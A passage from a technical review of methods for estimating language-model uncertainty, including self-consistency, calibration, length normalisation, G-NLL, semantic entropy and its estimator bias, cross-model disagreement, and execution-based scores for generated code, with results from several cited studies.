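The figures fit this fairly well. Accuracy is 77.0% at 10% coverage and 74.7% at 20%. If Si and colleagues used the same open version of NQ as *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024), their test set has just over 3,600 questions, so these coverage levels correspond to about 360 and 720 questions. The accuracy of an arbitrary 360 from a tied group of 720 would typically differ from the group's by about 1.6 points, so a gap of 2.3 points is not unusual. On the equal-accuracy subset, accuracy with self-consistency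 barely changes, from 71.5% at 20% coverage to 70.5% at 10%, while accuracy with the probability score rises from 75.3% to 82.5%.

Ties among questions with ten matching samples probably explain most of self-consistency's deficit, but perhaps not all of it. At 10% coverage, probability leads by 6.1 points on the full set and 12.0 on the subset. At 20%, where the order within the tied group would no longer matter, it still leads by 2.7 and 3.8, though this remaining lead could be noise. Si and colleagues don't report how many questions had ten matching samples, so the size of the tied group is an inference from the shape of the curve. They also didn't try breaking the ties with the probability score.

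### Calibration, prompts and transfer

The next table shows how well calibrated the scores were, with ECE and Brier scores as fractions. The last column shows $a(1-a)$, the Brier score that would result from giving every answer the system's average accuracy $a$ as its score.

| Dataset and score | ECE | Brier | Brier of a constant score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ, DPR-BERT | 0.294 | 0.335 | 0.231 |
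| NQ, probability | 0.189 | 0.233 | 0.241 |
| NQ, self-consistency | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.240 |
| TriviaQA, probability | 0.038 | 0.159 | 0.193 |
| TriviaQA, self-consistency | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| HotpotQA, probability | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.209 |
| HotpotQA, self-consistency | 0.207 | 0.199 | 0.204 |

Self-consistency is better calibrated on the two harder datasets and worse on TriviaQA. Most of the errors came from overconfidence. On HotpotQA, the raw probability score is a worse forecast than a constant forecast, but answering only the 10% of questions with the highest scores raises accuracy from 29.8% to 68.1%.

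Adding solved examples to the prompt made GPT-3 more accurate on NQ without steadily improving its calibration. Accuracy rose from 37.0% with two examples to 38.8% with eight, 40.5% with 16 and 42.8% with 64. The ECE of the probability score rose from 0.117 with two examples to 0.244 with eight, then fell to 0.189 with 16 and 0.134 with 64. Si and colleagues give no coverage results for these prompts, so the effect on the ranking of answers is unknown.

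GPT-3 did nearly as well with prompt examples from another dataset as with examples from the dataset being tested. With NQ examples, it scored 73.0% on TriviaQA with an ECE of 0.016, compared with 73.8% and 0.038 with TriviaQA's own examples. On HotpotQA, switching to NQ examples lowered accuracy from 29.8% to 27.7% and barely changed the ECE, from 0.250 to 0.241. DPR-BERT, which was trained on NQ, had an ECE of 0.331 on TriviaQA and 0.457 on HotpotQA. The two models' results are not quite comparable, because training on NQ changed DPR-BERT's weights, while a few examples in a prompt don't change GPT-3's.

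### Is it right to normalise for length?

Si and colleagues tested only the normalised probability, so their results don't show whether normalising helped. Normalising can also introduce its own bias. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on translation, news summaries and school mathematics. They then fitted a straight line to uncertainty against output length. Longer outputs looked less certain when measured by plain sequence probability but more certain when measured by perplexity, which suggests that dividing by length overcorrects.

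Whether such a trend is an error depends on the task. Vashurin and colleagues found that translation quality hardly varied with length, while longer solutions to the mathematics problems were less often right and longer summaries were slightly better. Their remedy for translation is to predict the uncertainty from length alone, $\hat u = \alpha N + \beta$, and subtract the prediction from the score. For the other tasks they also fit quality against length, $\hat q = \delta N + \gamma$, and use

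$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - \hat u - \hat q,$$

so that a length associated with poor quality still counts against the answer. The first line needs no labels, but the second requires outputs that someone has already graded. They report that the correction improved even the scores that were supposed to be free of length bias.

*TokUR* (2025) reports that normalising the log-likelihood by length lowered its AUROC on all three sets of mathematics problems tested, and that solution length alone was a competitive confidence score. A long solution often means that the problem is hard or the reasoning has gone wrong, and normalising discards that information. Normalising is therefore best justified where length reflects wording rather than difficulty. The choice probably matters less for answers of a few words, like most of those in NQ and TriviaQA.

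### One answer against ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues argue for dropping both the normalisation and the sampling. Their score, G-NLL, takes the answer from *greedy decoding*, in which the software picks the most probable token at every step, and sums the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \max_{s_i} p(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

This is the plain product from the first example on a logarithmic scale, so it ranks answers by confidence in the same order. A low value means high confidence.

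The justification for G-NLL starts from how one penalises a prediction. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome, the expected penalty under the model's own distribution is its *predictive entropy*, which measures how spread out the probability is over all possible strings. If the penalty is 0 when the outcome is the model's most probable string and 1 otherwise, the expected penalty is 1 minus the probability of that string. G-NLL only approximates the ranking by this second quantity because it uses the string found by greedy decoding, which may not be the most probable one. For instance, greedy decoding can miss a slightly less likely first token that leads to a much more likely continuation.

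The second quantity is also easier to estimate. Suppose the log-probabilities of all strings lie between $a$ and $b$, and strings within $\epsilon$ of the best one have total probability $P$. To come within $\epsilon$ of the true value, except with probability $\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$\frac{1}{P}\log\frac{1}{\delta} \;\text{ samples for the maximum,}\qquad \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\;\text{ for the entropy.}$$

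With the invented values $P = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.5$, $b - a = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the maximum takes 6 samples and the entropy takes 738. Both are worst-case guarantees, and fewer samples may be enough in practice. The entropy takes more because it depends on the whole distribution, including strings that rarely turn up, while one good sample is enough to find the maximum.

Aichberger and colleagues also tested how well the measures pick out correct answers, since a quantity can be estimated precisely and still be a poor guide to correctness. They used six models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba, each before and after training to follow instructions. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ and a set of elementary mathematics problems. G-NLL used one answer per question, and the other measures used ten. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721,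 compared with 0.677 for predictive entropy and 0.707 for the best sampling method, which uses only how the ten answers divide into groups with the same meaning and is therefore closely related to self-consistency.

G-NLL came first in 13 of 18 comparisons. It trailed in all three for the instruction-tuned 70B model, the largest and most assistant-like of the six, where it scored 0.562 against 0.600 on full-sentence answers. Its advantage was clearest for short answers, where almost every token belongs to the fact in question. How answers were graded mattered more than which signal was used. For short answers from the 8B base model, the AUROC of G-NLL was 0.824 with grading by word overlap and 0.726 with grading by another language model.

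An operator who can see token probabilities therefore has little reason to generate ten samples of a short factual answer unless a test on the model in question shows a benefit. The single answer used instead needs to be the greedy one. On TriviaQA, the likelihood of a randomly sampled answer was significantly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the likelihood of the greedy answer, while a wider search for the most probable string improved little on the greedy answer.

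### When a model repeats the same mistake

A model's samples may all agree because the model knows the answer or because it has learned the same misconception from many documents. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often samples agree on a wrong answer, using 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computing course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Each participant was assigned questions from GPQA Diamond and the AIME mathematics competition and asked each question 50 times at temperature 1.

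Agreement among samples always correlated positively with the correctness of the majority answer, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its error rate over all cases was 52%, so withholding answers below 80% agreement would have lowered the error rate by only four percentage points. The same threshold would have helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which reached it in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those, compared with 48% overall.

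More samples would not have exposed these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though the participants wrote their own prompts. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across orders only 56% of the time, and mini's only 35%. Some of the agreement therefore came from the models favouring a particular letter, which wouldn't happen with free-text answers. Ding also notes that a few questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, which inflates the count of confident errors.

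Reasoning before answering helped somewhat. For GPT-4.1 mini, 39% of answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong without written reasoning, compared with 28% with it. In a small check on newer models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, the share was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. The difference between the two is uncertain with so few questions, but high agreement did not guarantee a correct answer in either model.

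Agreement is still useful for deciding how many answers to sample. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. The rule used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with no increase in errors.

### Can other models expose the mistake?

If one model has a fixed misconception, a model from another company may not share it. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built a score on this idea. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be answers from the model under test, $r^{(i)}_1, \dots, r^{(i)}_n$ answers from the $i$-th of $m$ models in a comparison group, and $s$ a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Then

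$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad T = 1 - \frac{1}{m\,n^2}\sum_{i,k,j} s(r_k, r^{(i)}_j), \qquad E = T - A.$$

$A$ is the disagreement among the model's own answers, and $E$ is the extra disagreement with the group's answers. Hamidieh and colleagues present the total uncertainty, $T$, as the sum of the two, which equals the average dissimilarity between the model's answers and the group's. If a model always answers "Sydney" and the others always answer "Canberra", $A$ is zero but $T$ is positive.

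The group had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. To keep the comparison fair, $T$ and $A$ used ten answers each: $T$ used two from each model, and $A$ used ten from one model. The table shows results for six of the ten tasks, averaged over the five models. CoQA contains conversational questions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

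| Task | AUROC, $A$ | AUROC, $T$ | Accuracy at 80% coverage, $A$ | Accuracy at 80% coverage, $T$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.73 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| CoQA | 0.66 | 0.80 | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| NQ | 0.68 | 0.73 | 57.2% | 57.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.65 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.56 | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The total score has the higher average AUROC on every task and a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve. At 80% coverage, though, the improvements are small, and accuracy is lower on the last two tasks. Each task had only 100 questions. The models answered 93% to 97% of the CoQA questions correctly, so the large AUROC gain on that task is based on only three to seven wrong answers per model. The HotpotQA gain is more reliable because each model gave 29 to 42 wrong answers.

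Drawing more samples from the same model helped less than using answers from different models. In a separate run on TriviaQA, going from 5 to 20 samples raised the AUROC of $A$ for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.78 to 0.81, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. Using answers from different models also helped with larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models have since been superseded.

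Disagreement between models can mislead when one model can answer questions that the others can't. On GSM8K, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. Hamidieh and colleagues found that $E$ worked best on tasks where the models tend to get the same questions right. It worked badly on summaries, because two good summaries can differ a lot. An operator who already runs five models could also let them vote on the answer. The study doesn't evaluate voting, since it grades only the first answer of the model under test.

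A more basic limit is that different models can share a misconception. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times out of 15 (67%), compared with an expected 31% if their wrong choices were unrelated. For Sonnet 4.6, it was 10 out of 14 (71%), compared with an expected 38%. The rate for Opus 4.7, 6 out of 12 (50%), was also above the expected 27%, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and on at least one of those they all chose the same option, so the answer key may be wrong there.

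## Why measure uncertainty over meanings instead of strings?

Dividing by length adjusts a score for how long an answer is, but not for how many ways there are to word it. The effect of rewording is clearest in predictive entropy, whose formula is

$$H(x) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\,\log p(s \mid x).$$

The entropy is zero if the model always writes the same string, and it rises as the probability spreads over more strings. (Logarithms in this section are natural.) There are too many possible strings to compute the sum directly, but it equals the average of $-\log p(s \mid x)$ over answers sampled from the model. The model computes $p(s \mid x)$ exactly for each answer it writes, so averaging over a few samples gives an *unbiased* estimate, meaning that over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true entropy.

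Kadavath and colleagues estimated predictive entropy from 200 samples per question at temperature 1. They hypothesized that a model repeats its answer when it can answer correctly and varies it when it can't. Consistent with this, the TriviaQA questions that their 52-billion-parameter model answered correctly had lower entropy on average. Lower entropy also went with a higher success rate for that model on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems with automatic tests. But across four models, the smallest with 800 million parameters, the AUROC on HumanEval fell as model size increased.

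The larger models solved harder problems, but they often wrote several different correct programs for the same problem. These programs can differ in their variable names or in their whole method, and each difference adds to the entropy. Kadavath and colleagues also combined 30 sampled answers into one text and measured how well the model predicted it, and this showed the same decline on HumanEval. They concluded that entropy is not a robust sign of whether a model knows an answer, especially for large models.

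### From strings to meanings

Kuhn and colleagues proposed to measure the spread over meanings instead. Their method samples $M$ answers, puts those with the same meaning into a group $c$, and adds up the probabilities within each group. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the result:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

"Semantic Uncertainty" (Kuhn et al., 2023) uses the question "What is the capital of France?" as an example. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, predictive entropy and semantic entropy are both 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", predictive entropy is still 0.94 because the string probabilities are the same. Semantic entropy drops to 0.33 because the first two answers have the same meaning and form one group with probability 0.9.

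Two answers are grouped as having the same meaning if each entails the other. Entailment is judged by DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than the one under test, trained on labelled sentence pairs. Its input includes the question before each answer, because "Paris" asserts nothing by itself but entails "The capital of France is Paris" when given as a reply to the question. The software compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches in both directions. In the worst case, ten answers require 45 comparisons.

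Comparing each answer only with the first member of a group assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This is true of meanings but not always of a classifier's outputs, so the groups can depend on the order in which the software processes the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it caused no noticeable problem in practice.

Grouping answers by meaning also lets self-consistency work on free text, because it determines which answers count as the same. But self-consistency and entropy over the groups are different scores. Suppose ten samples for one question split into a group of six and a group of four, while ten samples for another split into a group of six and four groups of one. Self-consistency, the share of samples in the largest group, is 0.6 for both questions. If each group's probability is its share of the samples, the entropy is 0.67 for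 the first question and 1.23 for the second.

### An average with the wrong weights

Nobody can list every wording of a meaning, so Kuhn and colleagues add up only the sampled wordings, and then estimate the entropy over the $|C|$ groups as

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log p(C_i \mid x).$$

They call this estimator unbiased, but as written it gives every group the same weight, no matter how improbable. The table shows its values for three distributions, assuming their probabilities are known exactly.

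| Probabilities of the meanings | True entropy | Average over groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Merging "Paris" and "It's Paris" barely changes the literal estimate, from 1.30 to 1.20. Worse, a model that splits evenly between two meanings appears more certain than one that puts 90% on Paris. Averaging over samples instead of groups would fix the weights and bring the estimate back to 0.33, because Paris would count about nine times for every London. Even then, the estimate would be unbiased only if the group probabilities were exact, and they leave out every wording that wasn't sampled.

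In a separate paper from the one that proposed G-NLL, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, inspected the code behind the 2023 results and found that it used the average over groups. They argue that the formula would require sampling meanings directly, which they say is impossible. That goes a little too far, since anyone who samples an answer and notes its group has sampled a meaning. The real fault, which their appendix identifies, is that the groups in the average don't appear in proportion to their probabilities. Their corrected version weights each group by its estimated probability $\hat p$, scaled so that the sampled groups sum to one:

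$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \hat p(C_i \mid x)\,\log \hat p(C_i \mid x).$$

The table shows their AUROCs for the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, with ten answers per question. The last column adds a targeted way of sampling.

| Dataset | Average over groups | Corrected | Corrected, targeted sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.840 |
| CoQA | 0.745 | 0.767 | 0.768 |
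| TruthfulQA | 0.438 | 0.864 | 0.927 |

On the first two sets, the correction adds at most about two points, so grouping still helped despite the faulty weights. On TruthfulQA, where the answers are whole sentences, the original formula was no better than chance for any of the four model sizes, while the corrected one was a strong signal. The size of that improvement warrants some caution because TruthfulQA's grading is unusual. An answer's grade is its similarity to the true reference answers minus its similarity to the false ones, and in one published example the reply "I have no comment" counts as correct.

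Aichberger and colleagues also got better results when they scaled the probabilities outside the logarithm but not inside it. If the unscaled probabilities of the sampled groups sum to $Z$, this variant equals the corrected entropy minus $\log Z$. The extra term, $-\log Z$, is larger when all the sampled answers are improbable, so the variant combines semantic entropy with the ordinary likelihood of the answers, which may account for some of the improvement.

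The best-known later version is in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024). They use the weighted sum, with the same scaled probabilities both as the weights and inside the logarithm. They explain that scaling is necessary because length-normalised "probabilities" can add up to more than one. They also introduce *discrete semantic entropy*, which ignores token probabilities and uses each group's share of the samples as its probability. For example, groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1 answers give an entropy of 1.09. This version works with models that return only text, and they report that it performs about as well as the full version.

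### How well does it pick out correct answers?

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, whose questions come with a passage that contains the answer. For each question, they graded one answer, found by searching for a high-probability string, and computed the entropy from ten further samples. They graded answers using a threshold of 0.3 on Rouge-L, a word-overlap score that measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, relative to their lengths. This rule gave the same grade as the researchers' hand grading for 96% of 200 TriviaQA answers and 89% of 200 CoQA answers.

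The table gives the results for the largest model. The last two columns show the average number of groups among the ten samples.

| Dataset | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, length-normalised entropy | AUROC, number of groups | Groups, right answers | Groups, wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.89 | 3.89 |
| CoQA | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 1.27 | 1.77 |

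Questions the model gets wrong tend to produce answers with more distinct meanings, as the method assumes. On TriviaQA, counting the groups of answers that share a meaning works almost as well as semantic entropy. On CoQA the count does much worse, probably because the ten samples mostly form one or two groups, so the count takes few distinct values. Semantic entropy beats length-normalised predictive entropy by only two or three points, and on CoQA the gap nearly vanishes with exact-match grading (0.675 against 0.673). All these figures come from the code that averaged over groups. Semantic entropy also beat P(True) on these models.

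Another of their baselines shows how rewording can distort a score. It searches for the two most likely strings and takes the gap between their probabilities, treating a large gap as high confidence. Its AUROC was just 0.54 with the 13-billion-parameter model on CoQA. The top two strings may be two wordings of the same answer, such as "Thomas Edison" and "Edison", and then the gap doesn't measure the model's confidence in that answer.

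Sampling at a higher temperature produces more varied answers, which reveal more of the alternatives, but also worse ones. A temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC on both datasets. Kadavath and colleagues had sampled at 1.0, which may have weakened their entropy scores, though the problem of varied correct programs remains. Farquhar and colleagues later also sampled at 1.0 and reported that their method was not particularly sensitive to such details.

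Temperature also affects the grouping. On 300 hand-labelled samples per dataset, DeBERTa's classifications matched the human labels 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA (the appendix gives 95.3%). At temperature 1.5, where many CoQA answers were jumbled words from the passage, agreement fell to 61%, and length-normalised entropy did better than semantic entropy.

Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had a much larger advantage over string entropy. They ran six open chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions about trivia, biology, mathematics and general knowledge, without supporting passages. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for length-normalised string entropy. The gap is probably wider because the answers were longer. These models replied in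 full sentences, averaging about 96 characters, while the reference answers in TriviaQA are mostly single words or short phrases. A sentence can be worded in far more ways without changing its meaning. The corrected weights may also have contributed.

The paper in *Nature* also limits the method's purpose to detecting *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that another random draw could have produced a different one. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may sometimes name the right variant of KRAS and sometimes a wrong one, and semantic entropy detects that variation. Like self-consistency, it can't detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. Aichberger and colleagues express the same limit mathematically by dividing a model's total uncertainty into its semantic entropy and a second term, which measures how far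 its predictions may lie from those of other models that the training data also support. Semantic entropy omits the second term, and nobody has a way to estimate it without heavy computation for models with billions of parameters.

### What ten samples miss

The count-based version has its own statistical bias, which is to underestimate entropy. If a model could give eight different meanings for an answer, ten samples will often contain only four or five of them. The entropy estimated from ten samples can never exceed $\log 10$, or about 2.30, however many meanings are possible. *SENECA* (2026) notes that no estimator of discrete entropy is unbiased for every distribution.

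McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the shortfall on five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They took semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value and confirmed that the count-based entropy from ten samples is too low on average. To correct it, they borrowed from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $f_1$ of the $n$ samples belong to groups with only one member, an estimate of the sample's *coverage* is $\hat C = 1 - f_1/n$. (This is unrelated to the share of questions that a system answers.) Many single answers suggest that further sampling would turn up more new meanings. A standard correction then scales down the observed shares $\hat p_i$ and gives extra weight to rare groups:

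$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \,\log(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C \hat p_i)^n}.$$

For the groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the coverage is 0.8, and the correction raises the entropy from 1.09 to 1.42. The denominator is the chance that a group appears at least once in $n$ samples. This chance is lower for rare groups, so dividing by it gives the ones that did appear more weight, to account for those that didn't.

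McCabe and colleagues replace $\hat C$ with an estimate that also uses graded entailment scores. Their estimate lowered the mean squared error by about one to two thirds in all 20 pairings of model and dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 0.68 to 0.45 on HotpotQA and from 1.68 to 0.80 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each.

A more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily rank answers better. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), which uses semantic entropy to measure the diversity of a model's output, argues that the estimate's bias is of order one over the sample size, so at a fixed sample size it is a nearly constant offset that leaves comparisons between methods intact. This argument is weaker for ranking questions, because the bias grows with the number of possible meanings. Its leading term is $(K-1)/2n$ for $K$ possible meanings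 and $n$ samples. With ten samples, the estimate is therefore about 0.05 too low for a question with two meanings and 0.20 too low for one with five, which shrinks the difference in entropy between them.

The corrected entropy detected wrong answers better than the other count-based entropies that McCabe and colleagues tested. Two simple estimates of the number of meanings, including unseen ones, did even better, outranking all but one of the other methods that need only the text. A corrected count may therefore be enough, and it is easier to explain to a user than an entropy.

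### The cost of sampling and grouping

More samples would reduce the bias, but generating them takes most of the computation. Kuhn and colleagues saw no significant gain beyond ten samples. Aichberger and colleagues tried to make each sample more informative. Their method starts from one answer and uses the entailment model to find the word whose replacement would most change the meaning. It substitutes a plausible alternative, such as "Schweitzer" for "Einstein" after "Albert", and lets the language model finish the sentence. If the language model is confident about the fact, it may continue with "didn't, but Albert Einstein did", which preserves the original meaning. Because the method forces the substitution, the calculation must reduce the resulting answer's weight to match how likely the language model was to write that word.

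Ten answers produced this way contained 74% more groups on CoQA than ten ordinary samples. They also needed 33% less computation, because the software reuses the start of the first answer. Yet the AUROC on CoQA in the earlier table hardly changed, at 0.768 against 0.767, so finding more alternatives doesn't by itself improve the ranking of answers. The formula for the weights also assumes that the method would always choose the same position for the substitution, which Aichberger and colleagues call a strong assumption.

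Grouping the answers by meaning also takes time. Kuhn and colleagues considered this time small compared with the time needed to generate the answers. But in the experiments for *SENECA*, generation took 30 to 35 hours of graphics-processor time, while grouping took about three days on an ordinary processor. For short factual answers, G-NLL needs only one generated answer and no grouping.

### When answers partly agree

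Two-way entailment treats two answers as either the same in meaning or different, with no degrees in between. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a confabulation. A stricter or looser rule would only change which answers are grouped together, because whether the exact day matters depends on what the user wanted to know.

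Graded similarity avoids the boundary. Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, convert each of the $M$ answers into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A function called a *kernel* turns the distance between two embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$ into a similarity, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. *Kernel entropy* is the negative average over all pairs:

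$$-\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(e_i, e_j), \qquad k(e_i,e_j) = \exp\!\left(-\gamma \lVert e_i - e_j\rVert^2\right).$$

If the kernel is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the expected value is minus the sum of the squared group probabilities. It is −0.42 for Paris, Rome and London and falls to −0.82 when "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", so a lower value still means less uncertainty. Unlike the estimators above, this estimator is unbiased even with a few samples, and it doesn't need token probabilities. Gruber and Buettner report that it beat semantic entropy and the other baselines in almost all cases on TriviaQA and CoQA, with OPT models of up to 13 billion parameters.

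They also found that in speech generation, kernel entropy correlated strongly with error but in the opposite direction, because the outputs that the model rendered badly were also the least varied. The link between variety and error should therefore be tested for each task. With text, the result also depends on what the embedding treats as similar. An embedding that places "Paris" and "Rome" close together because both are European capitals would make a real disagreement look small.

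Another fix is to allow fractional counts of groups. McCabe and colleagues describe a measure by Lin and colleagues that treats each answer as a point in a network. The link between two answers is weighted by the probability that one entails the other, averaged over both directions. The measure sums $\max(0, 1-\lambda_i)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of a matrix that describes the network. If the answers fall into three completely separate groups, three eigenvalues are zero and the sum is about 3. Weak links between the groups lower the sum. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses similar eigenvalue methods to form the groups, then proves that the estimated entropy approaches the true value as the number of texts grows, as long as the number of meanings grows more slowly. Its simulations use 30 to 70 texts, several times the usual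 ten.

Two long answers, such as biographies of the same person, can agree on every fact they share and still fail the entailment test because each includes something the other omits. Farquhar and colleagues therefore checked one claim at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, then extracted 150 claims and labelled them true or false. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers computed the count-based entropy of those three answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the questions.

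With four texts, the entropy for one question can take only five values, so averaging over several questions also makes the score finer. The averaged score separated true claims from false ones better than a version of P(True) adapted to paragraphs, and better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. However, once a system withheld more than about 20% of the claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with the P(True) version. The procedure tests only what the biography includes, so it can't detect important omissions.

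### Programs that behave alike

Code is where Kadavath and colleagues saw string entropy fail, but it also offers a direct test of sameness, because one can run two programs and compare the results. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, sample ten programs, run each on the same ten automatically generated inputs, and group those with identical results on all ten. They then measure how far apart the groups are. The distance $d_{ij}$ between two groups is the share of inputs on which their results differ, with slightly lower costs when both programs crash. If $c^*$ is the group that contains the program shown to the user and $p_i$ is the share of samples in group $i$, the uncertainty is

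$$\text{DSDE} = \sum_{i \neq c^*} p_i\, d_{c^*,i}.$$

Suppose seven of ten programs agree with the one shown, two differ from it on one input in ten, and one differs on every input. The score is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12. If the two programs differed on every input instead, the score would rise to 0.30, but the semantic entropy would stay at 0.80.

The table compares this score with semantic entropy on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. AUROC measures how well each score separates programs that pass all the tests from those that don't. The correlations are between each score and the share of tests passed, so a good uncertainty score should have a strongly negative correlation.

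| Model | AUROC, distance | Pearson, distance | Spearman, distance | AUROC, semantic entropy | Pearson, semantic entropy | Spearman, semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.844 | −0.622 | −0.620 | 0.605 | −0.240 | −0.237 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.844 | −0.624 | −0.624 | 0.607 | −0.240 | −0.238 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.808 | −0.532 | −0.512 | 0.639 | −0.237 | −0.242 |
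| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.825 | −0.611 | −0.461 | 0.687 | −0.275 | −0.287 |

The first two rows are suspiciously similar, given that one model solved 31% of the problems and the other 49%, and the paper reports identical figures for both models for a third method. The results for the other two models are safer evidence, and the distance-based score is clearly better there too.

Besides graded distance, the two scores differ in how they compare programs. The semantic entropy baseline used a language model to judge whether two programs were equivalent, while He and colleagues ran them. DiffTrust, a rival method, helps separate the two effects because it also runs the programs but records only whether they disagree. Its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.69, so running the code doesn't explain the whole gain. The new score took about 6 seconds per problem, compared with 13 for semantic entropy, because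 it needs no second model.

The main results depend on inputs made by altering the benchmark's own test cases, which a user with a new problem might not have. Without these inputs, the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787. It was lower still on BigCodeBench, at 0.668. Tasks in that benchmark often allow several valid outputs, so two correct programs can behave differently, and requiring identical results is too strict a test of whether they are equivalent. For these tasks, He and colleagues grouped programs by which parts of the specification they satisfied, but the correlation between uncertainty and the share of tests passed was still only about −0.3.

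## Can a model judge whether its own answer is right?

Comparing samples can't expose a mistake that the model repeats every time, and few answers can be tested by running them. Kadavath and colleagues developed another approach, P(True), which shows the model its own answer and has it classify the answer as true or false. This works only if models give sensible probabilities to the labels "True" and "False", so the researchers tested that first.

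### From lettered options to true or false

Kadavath and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's *base models*, which have learned only to predict text, with no further training as assistants. The models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The first questions were multiple-choice ones from BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. Each option had a letter, and the model had to write only the letter. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt included solved examples. It was worse in BIG Bench's default format, where the model must write out the chosen option in full, which brings back the problem of varied wording.

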